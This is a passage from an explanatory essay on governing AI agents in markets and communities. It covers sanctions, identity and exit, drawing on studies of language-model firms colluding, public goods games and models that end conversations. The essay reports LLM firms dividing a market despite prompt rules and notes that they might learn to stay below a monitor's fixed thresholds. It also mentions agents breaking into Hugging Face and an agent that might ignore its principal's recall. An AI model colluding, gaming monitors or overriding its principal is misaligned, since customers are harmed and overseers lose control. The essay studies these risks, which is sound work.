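The agent then decides whether to accept the norm. An autonomous agent accepts it only if it believes that doing so serves one of its own goals, such as avoiding a fine, having a good reputation or helping an auction run smoothly. Accepting the norm gives the agent a new goal, but it may still break the norm later if another goal matters more. Some people follow a norm for its own sake, even when nobody could catch them breaking it.

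This matters to a host because detecting violations takes a lot of resources, and participants who accept a rule need less watching. But a host can't see why a participant obeys. A buyer's agent that has behaved well for a month may have accepted the rules, or it may not yet have had a profitable chance to break them.

### A market with a governance graph

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents obey a rule that nobody enforces. Its simulated market has two firms, each run by a language model told to maximise long-run profit. Every round, each firm chooses how much to produce of two products, A and B. The more the firms produce in total, the lower the price (Cournot competition).

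The firms can't talk to each other, but they can still collude by dividing the market. The market comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the reverse costs. The models running the firms soon had each one nearly monopolising the product it could make for less. With the study's demand figures, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round by competing and $1,800 by selling only that product. Dividing the market would therefore earn each firm about $356 more a round, and customers would pay about $70 instead of $63.

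A governance graph is a published map of the standings that a participant can have, the evidence that moves it from one standing to another, and the consequences of each move. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, set out the general idea but report no results. In the market, a firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". Each round works as follows:

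1. Each firm reads a notice with its own standing, the other firm's standing, any penalties and advice on how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. A detector called the Oracle, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, checks the public record for signs of collusion. These include one firm dominating a product and a firm concentrating on a single product.
4. If the signs cross fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. Another program, the Controller, can then change the firm's standing, but only in ways that the published graph allows.
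5. The Controller applies the consequence and adds the evidence to a permanent log.

A warning costs the firm nothing. A fine takes 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspension stops the firm's production for a fixed number of rounds. A firm can earn a credit with two clean rounds and use it to lower its fine by one level.

The deterrence condition gives a rough estimate of how likely a fine must be to deter a firm from dividing the market for one round. For a firm earning $1,800, the lowest fine is $630, which would be enough if the chance of a fine were at least 56 per cent. The highest fine is the full $1,800, which would be enough at a chance of about 20 per cent.

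Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this arrangement with two others. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the other, each firm's prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring, but nobody enforced the notice. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, for a total of six pairings. Each condition had 15 runs per pairing, or 90 runs in all.

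They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

| | No rules | Rule in the prompt only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

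The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The rule in the prompt had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

The threat of a fine alone rarely seems to have deterred the agents. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. In runs with sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round on average. The agents apparently tended to divide the market first and change course after the warnings and fines began.

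The effect is large and consistent, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the fines. The notices also repeatedly advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and the comparison had no condition with notices but no fines. Some of the improvement may have come from this specific, timely advice.

The collusion score also uses the same kinds of measures as the Oracle. If both firms cut their output of both products equally, prices would rise but the score could stay low. Profits fell by 16 per cent compared with no rules, which suggests more competition, but fines may account for some of the fall.

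Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms, no contracts and no entry or exit is much simpler than a real one. They set the thresholds to avoid false accusations but don't report how often the Oracle made them. A firm can work off a fine with clean rounds, but they don't describe any way for a firm that specialised for an innocent reason to appeal.

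### Punishment between players

The June 2026 working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that punishment didn't help at all in a different game, a simulated public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

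In one version, players can punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, who doesn't learn who assigned it.

Among people, the option to punish raised average final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, according to earlier laboratory studies that Teo used for comparison. The AI agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Their final contributions fell at every size when punishment was available, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents contributed about 8 to 16 tokens without punishment, so they had less room to improve than people did, but still some.

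The agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. The agents did not seem to be retaliating, as people who punish generous players sometimes are, because their punishments had almost no relation to the punishment they had received in the previous round. Changing the word "punishment" to "fee", "deduction" or "points" had no consistent effect.

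Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary finding, because it varied with model size and wording. Teo also warns that the software recorded answers it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than reported. The reported falls have no margins of error, and the smallest could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the agents may not have known they could be punished. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt, but none of its prompts for choosing a contribution mentions punishment. If the appendix is complete, agents deciding how much to contribute could at most see that their earnings had fallen, whereas people in the laboratory knew that others could punish them. The study is therefore weak evidence that punishment fails to deter AI agents.

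Other work suggests that agents may support cooperation more through rewards than punishment. In the games in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could choose whether to be in a group whose members could reward and punish each other. People punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the language models rewarded more than they punished, and some never punished. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did.

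### Why the two experiments differ

The Cournot firms faced a central program that applied published thresholds and paid nothing to punish. It told each firm where it stood and how to improve its standing. In Teo's game, players had to pay to punish each other, and no rule stated how much anyone should contribute. A player that lost tokens got no explanation and might have been punished for being generous.

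If generous players receive the most punishment, players who obey the rules are more likely to be punished than those who cheat. In the deterrence condition, f is then larger than p, so bigger penalties weaken deterrence. The Oracle could also make mistakes, but it aimed its sanctions at signs of collusion.

The studies also used different models: Teo's were small and open, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' were commercial. Comparing the two studies therefore can't establish which difference mattered most. A useful test would add a central program to Teo's game that fines anyone who contributes less than a set minimum, and would tell the agents about the minimum and the fine.

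### Punishing an agent that can start again

The firms in the Cournot market couldn't leave or change their names, and their notes carried over from round to round. But an agent on the open internet may be able to escape its record.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that takes new credentials after being sanctioned with owners who close a company to avoid its debts and reopen it under a new name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that each new agent starts from scratch, which makes it hard to deter the next one by punishing the last.

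A sanction can't cost an agent more than abandoning its account would. If an agent can replace its account for 2 euros and carry everything valuable over to the new one, a fine of 50 euros costs it only 2. A host can raise this limit by requiring a deposit. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 euros and a one-in-five chance of detection, the deposit would have to be 50 euros, which would also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it.

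Fines and prison may not deter an agent, even if it keeps its identity. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom. The Cournot agents had a reason to avoid fines because they were instructed to maximise profit. An agent instructed to get a message to as many people as possible might ignore a fine but change its behaviour if the host limited how many messages it could send.

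Hosts can punish an agent by limiting what it can do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests cutting off its communication channels, shared memory or tools. A host can also use "soft exclusion", which keeps the agent in the system but restricts it to a few trading partners or a probationary area. These measures protect others even if the agent is indifferent to punishment, because an agent without its payment tool can't make another bad payment.

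Other participants can apply such limits too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an agent report a breach and that, once someone has verified it, every agent dealing with the offender restrict the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, then restore it when the offender has put things right. Language models might also respond to disapproval alone from other agents, since they learned from human writing, but nobody knows whether disapproval changes their later conduct.

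### When the principal should pay

A principal usually keeps its name and money when its agent restarts. It can also change the agent's instructions, replace the agent's model or stop using the agent. If a wholesaler tells his agent to join a bidding ring, or could easily have noticed that the agent had joined one, fining the wholesaler makes more sense than fining the agent.

Fines on principals have to scale with the number of violations caught, because one principal can run many copies of an agent. Suppose a wholesaler runs twenty copies, each of which gains 10 euros from a violation, and the house has a one-in-five chance of catching each violation. The house will almost certainly catch at least one. If it charges a single fine of 50 euros, the wholesaler keeps 150 of his 200 euros. To offset his gain, it has to fine him 50 euros for every violation it catches, which comes to 200 on average.

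Fining the principal works less well if the principal couldn't have prevented the violation. Arbel and colleagues compare a legal system that punishes only principals to one in which Walmart alone is liable when an employee goes on a killing spree. The company should pay if it ordered the crime or hired carelessly, but the employee knew the plan and could most easily have stopped it. They argue that the same is true of AI agents, because watching every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. The principal may also be insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

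The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to its human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Fines would leave the AI managers less money for the computing power they need, which would give them a reason to follow the law and to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

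Nobody has tested this, and an A-corp with little money would have little to lose. The law might have to require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital, much as a host might require a deposit. When an agent bids on fish under a wholesaler's instructions, fining the wholesaler is simpler.

### Tracing an act to its principal

A host must be able to identify a principal in order to sanction it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes that someone can observe everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. It calls for a reliable way to trace an agent's action to a legally responsible person or organisation, available only through due process. Agents could then usually operate under pseudonyms while their principals remained accountable.

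*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains why such a path is often missing. The victim sees what the agent did, and the company that supplies the agent's language model has logs linking each request to a customer account, but neither can match the agent's actions to an account alone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. They established who was responsible only when they connected their investigations.

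Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make the match:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message.
3. It sends the signal to the model supplier, along with the short period in which the agent read it.
4. The supplier searches its logs from that period for the signal and finds the account.
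5. The supplier can then warn or suspend the customer, or hand over records if the law requires it.

They report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. A dishonest operator could filter out unusual codes, so they also designed signals, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, that the operator's software can't remove without making the agent worse at its job.

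The method doesn't cover agents whose language model runs on the operator's own hardware, because then no outside supplier has logs to search. It also requires an honest supplier and a way to reach the agent while it is still active. An account may not identify the person responsible, since someone may have stolen it.

Companies can also lose track of their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that share login details, serve several people without recording who requested each task, or were never linked to anyone in the company's identity system. It recommends giving each agent a permanent identifier and a named owner, and not letting it borrow its principal's login. A company following this advice would not let its agents act through a user's account the way Comet used a shopper's Amazon account.

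Delegation makes the record harder to follow. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to another, which uses an outside tool to get sensitive data. The log shows that the second agent requested the data but not that the first agent assigned the task. A host relying on that log might punish the wrong principal. To avoid this, each agent would have to record who gave it the task and pass that information on.

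Even when the record is complete, several parties may share responsibility for a violation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that responsibility could fall partly on the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its work and the company that employed them. If the host's rules made the company answerable when the agent joined, the host can fine the company and leave it to deal with its staff.

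## Leaving, removal and return

A company that keeps paying fines for its agents may decide that the fish market isn't worth the trouble and withdraw them. The auction house may also lose patience and expel them. Either way, the agents may leave business unfinished, and they may be able to return.

### The way out of an electronic institution

In the model by d'Inverno and colleagues, an agent can leave only if it is in the exit scene and not taking part in any other scene. When it leaves, the software deletes its process and takes its name off the list of agents present.

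The conditions on leaving protect whoever is dealing with the agent. A fish wholesaler's agent can use one process to bid in an auction while another settles the account for an earlier purchase. If the agent could abandon both, the auction house might be left with uncollected cod and an unpaid bill.

For each scene, the designer also lists the stages at which each role may enter and leave. In the worked example, buyers and the auctioneer can enter only at the start of the auction and leave only at the end. A buyer who decides partway through that he doesn't want the cod has to stay, but he doesn't have to bid.

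Rules like these can trap participants. d'Inverno and colleagues describe a faulty auction design that lets buyers leave at the end but not the auctioneer, who would have to stay forever. They therefore require that any role that can enter a scene can also reach a stage where it may leave. This guarantees that a way out exists, but the scene may never reach that stage. If the next stage depends on a message from another participant, that participant can hold everyone up by staying silent, unless the designer has added a time limit.

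The procedure also works badly when a principal switches off its agent. The agent never reaches the exit scene, so its process stays on record. The software refuses entry to any agent whose name already has a process, so on a literal reading the agent couldn't return under its own name.

As with the credit check, the formula doesn't quite match the description in words. It tests whether the process in the exit scene is also somewhere else, but not whether the agent has other processes elsewhere. Taken literally, it would let the wholesaler's agent sign out while another of its processes was still bidding.

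### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Leaving is often easier than complaining, which takes time and may achieve nothing.

Exit can correct a failing organisation if the people in charge notice it and care. A firm with competitors sees its sales fall, finds out why and improves the product. But exit can make things worse if the first to leave are the people who would have complained most effectively, because voice is then "fatally weakened" (Hirschman, 1994). The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways. Businesses with cargo to ship were the most likely to protest about poor service, but they switched to trucks. The railways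 lost their loudest critics, and managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the government subsidised them. Hirschman feared the same for state schools whose most demanding parents move their children to private ones.

Lock-in stops members from leaving, for example because they would lose their reputation or contacts. It gives them more reason to complain, and Hirschman thought that organisations with captive members could be designed to rely on voice. But a host that knows its members will stay can ignore their complaints, so lock-in can weaken voice as well as exit. Making it moderately hard to leave may work better than making it very easy or very hard, because members then complain before they go and the host still risks losing them.

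AI agents make exit easier. A shopping agent can compare ten shops in seconds and buy from whichever suits its instructions. The other nine may see that they lost a sale, but nobody tells them why, and the person using the agent may not know either.

Agents can also hide the departure of people. If a forum loses a hundred regular members and gains a hundred agents that post as often, its activity figures stay about the same. Its host is in much the same position as the railway managers, with the agents' posts in place of the subsidy. To see the loss, the host has to be able to tell people from agents and count them separately.

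### Do people leave when agents arrive?

There is little direct evidence on this. The losses among novice auction bidders and Zooniverse volunteers involved software simpler than AI agents, and neither case covers a community with a growing share of AI agents.

A forum that discovers undisclosed AI agents might lose some people because of the deception and others because of the checks that follow. Something similar happened in the 1990s to an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies, according to a news report quoted in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001). For months the parents exchanged messages with "Kim", who said she was 15 and turned out to be a fraud. Some of the parents felt betrayed, and many stopped posting. The group then agreed to let a coordinator check that members were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion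 put off some newcomers. This is only one anecdote, and the impostor was presumably human.

A proper study would have to compare similar communities that admitted agents at different times and measure how long their human members stayed. It would also have to separate people who left because of the agents from people who left because a chatbot now answers their questions. Departures could also lead to agents joining, since agents can more easily enter a community that is already losing its moderators.

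### What a removed participant loses

The formal model has fifteen operations, and none of them lets the host expel an agent. Real hosts do expel participants, and the force of the penalty depends on two quantities. Let V be what membership is worth to the participant, over and above what it could get elsewhere, and let C be the cost of coming back. After removal, the participant can stay out and lose V, or return and pay C. It will choose whichever is cheaper:

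loss = min(V, C)

Suppose a place at the fish auction is worth 200 euros to a buyer. If he can open a new account for 2 euros, removal, like a fine, costs him only 2 euros. If he can never return, removal costs him the full 200. But if he could do almost as well at the next harbour, his place might be worth only 5 euros, and even a lifelong ban would cost him just that.

This loss replaces the fine in the deterrence condition. In the earlier example, which called for a fine of 50 euros, removal deters only if V and C are both at least 50 euros. A host therefore has to make membership valuable and return expensive.

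The cost of returning, C, can include waiting. If membership is worth 1 euro a day, a 30-day delay for new accounts adds 30 euros to C. The host can also try to recognise participants it has removed. If each attempt to return costs c and the host spots a fraction r of them, a participant needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so C is c/(1 − r). If an account costs 2 euros and the host catches nine attempts in ten, returning costs 20 euros. If software can open accounts for a cent each, the same detection rate raises the cost to only 10 cents, so recognising returning agents does little good unless each attempt also costs something.

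Even if removing an offender deters nobody, it gives other participants some relief until the offender returns. A host also has to consider what a removed participant owes. If an auction house expels a buyer who has won some cod but hasn't paid for it, he may escape the bill. It would do better to block his new bids right away and close his account after he pays.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

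Free re-entry also costs participants who have never cheated. Friedman and Resnick show this with a game in which the members of a large community meet in random pairs each period. Each member either cooperates or cheats, and the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Cheat | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Everyone can look up each name's past actions. Each period, some members lose interest and leave, and the same number of newcomers join.

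If members can't change their names, a mild rule keeps them cooperating. Everyone cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperates with everyone else, including newcomers. The rule fails if members can change names freely, because a member can cheat for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, then take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

One alternative is for everyone to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this deters cheating completely, but a single malicious member or mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everyone. Under a more robust rule, veterans cooperate with one another but cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it.

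Suppose that one member in ten leaves each period, and that a veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1. To cancel that gain, she must expect to lose at least 1 by coming back as a newcomer, allowing for the one-in-ten chance that she would have left anyway. If the community is large and mistakes are very rare, veterans cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time under Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer can then expect about −0.05 in her first period, and a veteran about 1.06. The difference is about 1.11, and multiplying it by the nine-in-ten chance that the cheater would have stayed gives an expected loss of about 1.

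When a veteran cheats a newcomer, they gain 1 unit between them instead of 2. Over an average stay of ten periods, each member loses about half a unit, or 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring.

Friedman and Resnick prove that a large community whose members sometimes make mistakes can't do much better than this in any equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies from which no member gains by deviating alone. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers that they won't cheat and start again as newcomers themselves. The least wasteful way to ensure this is to let veterans take something from newcomers. Starting newcomers on low stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

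Real communities put newcomers at this kind of disadvantage. New sellers on the auction site eBay may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for their cheques to clear before the seller sends the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

AI agents could make these dues both higher and less fair. Weeks of suspicion may drive a human newcomer to give up, but a program can wait them out on fifty accounts at once. Its operator can also prepare spare accounts in advance, so that when the host removes one account, its replacement has already been through the period of suspicion. Friedman and Resnick's model doesn't cover this, because each member in it uses one name at a time.

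### Fees, bonds and lasting names

A host can replace dues with an entry fee, which lets veterans treat newcomers well from the start. Friedman and Resnick worry about fees mainly because people differ in wealth. Suppose a unit of payoff is worth 1 euro to a poor member and 100 euros to a rich one. The fee has to exceed 100 euros to stop the rich member from cheating and paying again. But ten periods of full cooperation are worth only 10 euros to the poor member, so he won't join.

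The host could share the fees among existing members, who would get back about what they paid if everyone stayed equally long. People who expected a short stay would still lose money, and others might stay just to collect the payments.

A bond is easier on honest members, since only members who misbehave forfeit it. But someone has to decide who has misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick doubted that people on the internet would trust a central authority to do it. Members of a fish market already rely on the auction house to judge disputes, so a bond works better there than in a loose network of strangers.

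Friedman and Resnick prefer a type of name that each person can get only once per community. They explain the cryptography with an envelope. A member writes her new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she hasn't had such a name before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the sheet. She takes the sheet out and shows it to the community. If she waits a while before using the name, the intermediary knows that she has one but not which one. Personhood credentials are a later, similar proposal.

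Members can still return under an ordinary name, but they gain nothing by it because everyone distrusts ordinary names. Newcomers with a lasting name can expect normal treatment. In the game with fixed names, one period of punishment is enough to deter cheating because the cheat can't escape it by changing names. A host that ties accounts to lasting identities can therefore use short suspensions where another host would need permanent bans.

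The scheme assumes that each member starts with one real identity, which is true of people but not of an agent that its operator can copy. For AI agents, the host would have to tie the lasting name to the principal. A ban would then remove every agent the principal runs. That is reasonable if the principal has three agents and all of them cheat, but harsh if only one of its thousand agents malfunctions.

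### Who decides that an AI agent leaves

In the formal model, the agent decides whether to leave, but others can also make that decision. The wholesaler can recall his agent, the auction house can remove it, and the company that supplies its language model can close the account it runs on. An agent on iLands can also stop because it has run out of tokens, without anyone deciding that it should leave.

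The difference matters when the agent has made promises. If the wholesaler switches off his agent just after it has won the cod, he should still have to pay. Otherwise, he could cancel any purchase he regretted by switching off the agent. If the auction house removes the agent by mistake, it has a weaker claim against him for anything the agent then fails to do.

The agent and its principal might also disagree about when to leave. An agent told to find the cheapest cod might calculate that it should stay for one more auction after the wholesaler has told it to stop. The wholesaler's decision should win, because he has to pay for what the agent does. It would make sense for the house to accept his recall even if the agent hasn't reached the exit scene, as long as he takes over its unfinished business.

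### Models that can end a conversation

Some developers have let language models end conversations with users. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did so when a classifier fired or when its instructions required it to withdraw from a confrontation, and users complained that it ended conversations too often. Auren, a personal growth app built on Claude, has a tool that lets the model block a user permanently or for a period it chooses.

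In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models a similar ability in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) presents this mainly as a precaution for the models' welfare. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but wanted easy ways to reduce the risk in case they did. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and had tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

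Claude models may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic told them not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. For The Decoder's article *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist tried to provoke a model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting.

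The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation but can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending the conversation hardly penalizes the user, because coming back takes almost no effort. It also gives the model limited protection, since an abusive user can carry on in the next chat.

### How often models choose to leave

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) measured how often models leave conversations when given the choice. The researchers offered the choice in three ways: a tool the model could call, a phrase it could write, and a question after each reply asking whether it wanted to continue. Fish works at Anthropic, and Ensign did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

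First, they took real conversations between people and chatbots and had three open models answer each user message in turn. The models left 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

Those rates are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, which by itself seemed to make leaving up to four times as likely. The direct question also produced false positives. When a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model sometimes translated the question instead of answering it. About 22 per cent of one model's apparent decisions to leave were false positives. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate rates of 0.06 to 7 per cent.

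The researchers then wrote 1,630 single-message prompts based on situations in which models had left conversations, and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open models. Nearly nine in ten prompts asked for something harmful, so these figures don't indicate how often the models would leave ordinary conversations.

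Models left conversations for reasons that included abuse, harmful requests, disgusting topics, emotional messages and users pretending to be the assistant. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Its stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information.

Leaving was also different from refusing. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, tended to make the two models tested with them refuse less often but leave more often.

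### Whether this counts as exit

The jailbreak result is perhaps the best reason to call this exit, because a jailbroken model that complies with a request but takes the chance to leave has not refused. People also sometimes comply with a demand and then leave as soon as they can. Ensign and colleagues point out that if models turn out to have interests, an option to leave would give them a basic condition of voluntary participation.

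But the instructions stated that the models' choice would not affect the current conversation, so the study measured choices that had no consequences. The choices also depended heavily on how the experimenters asked. Models chose to leave in noticeably different situations under the three methods, which is hard to explain if they have one underlying wish to leave. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That is true, but people can usually confirm a preference by acting on it and living with the result.

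Claude's ability to end a chat has real effects, but it is an odd kind of exit. A buyer who leaves the fish market goes home or to another market. When Claude ends a chat, it has nowhere else to go, and other copies of the same model keep talking to other users, possibly including the one it just cut off. Anthropic also decides when Claude may use the ability. Ending a chat looks more like a committee chair closing a meeting than a participant leaving, because the power comes with a role and the host can take it back.

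An agent that trades or negotiates for someone could leave in a fuller sense, by abandoning one market for another. Its principal wouldn't want it to leave whenever a seller corrected its arithmetic, as Qwen might. Ensign and colleagues suggest milder options, such as a temporary timeout or letting a model skip a reply without ending the conversation. If the agent had unfinished business, a pause would also give its principal time to take over.

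## How the choice to join changes what rules can achieve

If buyers can leave a fish auction, its rules can't be so burdensome that they outweigh the benefit of buying there. Economists call this limit the participation constraint. A participant joins or stays only if it expects to get at least as much from the system as from its outside option, meaning what it would get outside the system.

### How strict a rule can be

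Suppose a fishmonger earns 200 euros a month by buying at the auction and would earn 160 by buying directly from the boats. The auction then requires every buyer to have his van inspected. If inspections cost 30 euros a month, he still earns 170 and stays, but if they cost 50, he would earn only 150, so he buys from the boats instead.

A rule can also make the market more valuable to the people who obey it. A compliant member stays if

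B + b − c ≥ U

where B is what he earned before the rule, b is what the rule adds, c is what it costs him to obey, and U is his outside option. If restaurants pay more for fish from inspected vans, and this adds 25 euros a month to the fishmonger's earnings, he will accept inspections that cost up to 65 euros. A strict rule can therefore keep members, or even attract them, if it makes everyone else behave better.

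Wrongful fines are also a cost of membership. When the house wrongly fined one honest buyer in twenty, it needed a fine of about 67 euros to deter cheats. An honest buyer then loses about 3.30 euros on average each time he could have cheated but didn't. If each of those occasions is worth only 3 euros more to him than his next best option, he leaves without ever having broken a rule. The fine S therefore has to satisfy a second condition besides deterrence:

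f × S ≤ V

Here f is again the chance of fining an honest buyer, and V is how much more each occasion is worth to him than his outside option. With these numbers, no fine satisfies both conditions, so the house has to make fewer mistakes before any fine can work.

In a system with people and AI agents, the same rule can burden participants very differently. A ten-page form for each purchase might take a fishmonger an hour, while a wholesaler's agent could fill it in for a few cents. A host that adds paperwork to slow the agents down may mostly drive away people.

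### Whether AI agents use their outside option

The constraint describes how a sensible participant would act, but some AI agents don't act that way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on a bargaining game in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally, a player who rejects the offer gets nothing. In one version, a player who rejected it got 40 points, so the player should have rejected anything lower and accepted anything higher.

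Only one model put its limit there, and it was also the only one of the twelve trained for reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests it had picked up the limit people typically use in the normal game, about a third of the total. Two models became more willing to accept low offers when refusing began to earn them points.

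These were fairly small models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may do better. But a host can't assume that an agent is well served because it stays, since staying may be a poor decision that harms the agent's principal.

### A joint project that players may decline

A system's benefits often depend on who else joins and how they behave. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues studied this in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (2002), using a public goods game that players can refuse to play.

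Five randomly chosen members of a large population can each take part in a joint project. Contributors join and pay 1 into a pot. Defectors join and pay nothing. Loners stay out and get a safe payoff of 1. The project triples the pot and shares it equally among everyone who joined, including the defectors.

If all five contribute, the pot of 5 grows to 15 and each player receives 3, a net gain of 2. If all five defect, each gets 0. A player who stays out therefore does worse than one in a group of contributors but better than one in a group of defectors.

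In a group of five, a player who contributes 1 gets back only 3/5 of it, or 0.6, so defecting yields 0.4 more whatever the others do. If nobody could stay out, everyone would end up defecting and getting 0. When players can leave, defectors do better outside, where they get 1, and groups shrink as they go. In a group of two, a player who contributes 1 gets back 3/2, or 1.5, so contributing becomes the better choice. Contributors then become more common, more people join, and groups grow until defecting is the better choice again. The population therefore cycles from defecting to staying out to contributing, and back to defecting.

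A defector still earns more than a contributor in the same group, even in a group of two. Contributors can nevertheless earn more on average, because more of them are in good groups. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5:

| | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 8 contributors, 2 defectors | 3 | 4 |
| Group with 2 contributors, 8 defectors | 0 | 1 |
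| Average over both groups | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The cycle keeps contributions from dying out, but if players occasionally copy others who are doing better, their average payoff over time is exactly 1, the same as if the project had never existed. This is better than the 0 they would get in a compulsory project, but on average they get none of the project's potential gains. In the example with groups of five, about 46 per cent of the population stays out on average, according to the formulas, and the rest is divided evenly between contributors and defectors.

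Contributors do better when players interact only with their neighbours on a grid, because they can cluster together. When players can opt out for the same safe payoff of 1, contributors survive if the multiplier is above 2, compared with about 3.9 when everyone has to take part. But at low multipliers the average payoff can fall below 1, so everyone would be better off without the project. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online tutorial on this work, reports that a 2003 experiment with people confirmed the cycles.

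### Punishment among volunteers

Suppose some contributors also punish, giving up 0.3 for each defector in their group to reduce that defector's payoff by 1. One punisher in a group with four defectors ends up with −1.6, while the defectors each end up with −0.4. With four punishers and one defector, the defector ends up with −1.6 and the punishers with 1.1 each. Punishment therefore works once it is common, but the first punishers end up worse off than the defectors they punish.

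Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that the option to stay out can solve this problem. When defectors take over, members start leaving. A lone punisher among loners has nobody to play with and gets the safe payoff of 1, like everyone else. If two punishers meet, they get 2 each, and others start copying them. Punishers can then become common without first facing many defectors.

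Contributors who don't punish can spread among loners in the same way, but defectors soon exploit them and the cycle starts again. When punishers take over, they can hold off defectors for a long time, but not permanently. Contributors who never punish do just as well as punishers while there is nobody to punish, and if they replace enough of the punishers, defecting becomes advantageous again.

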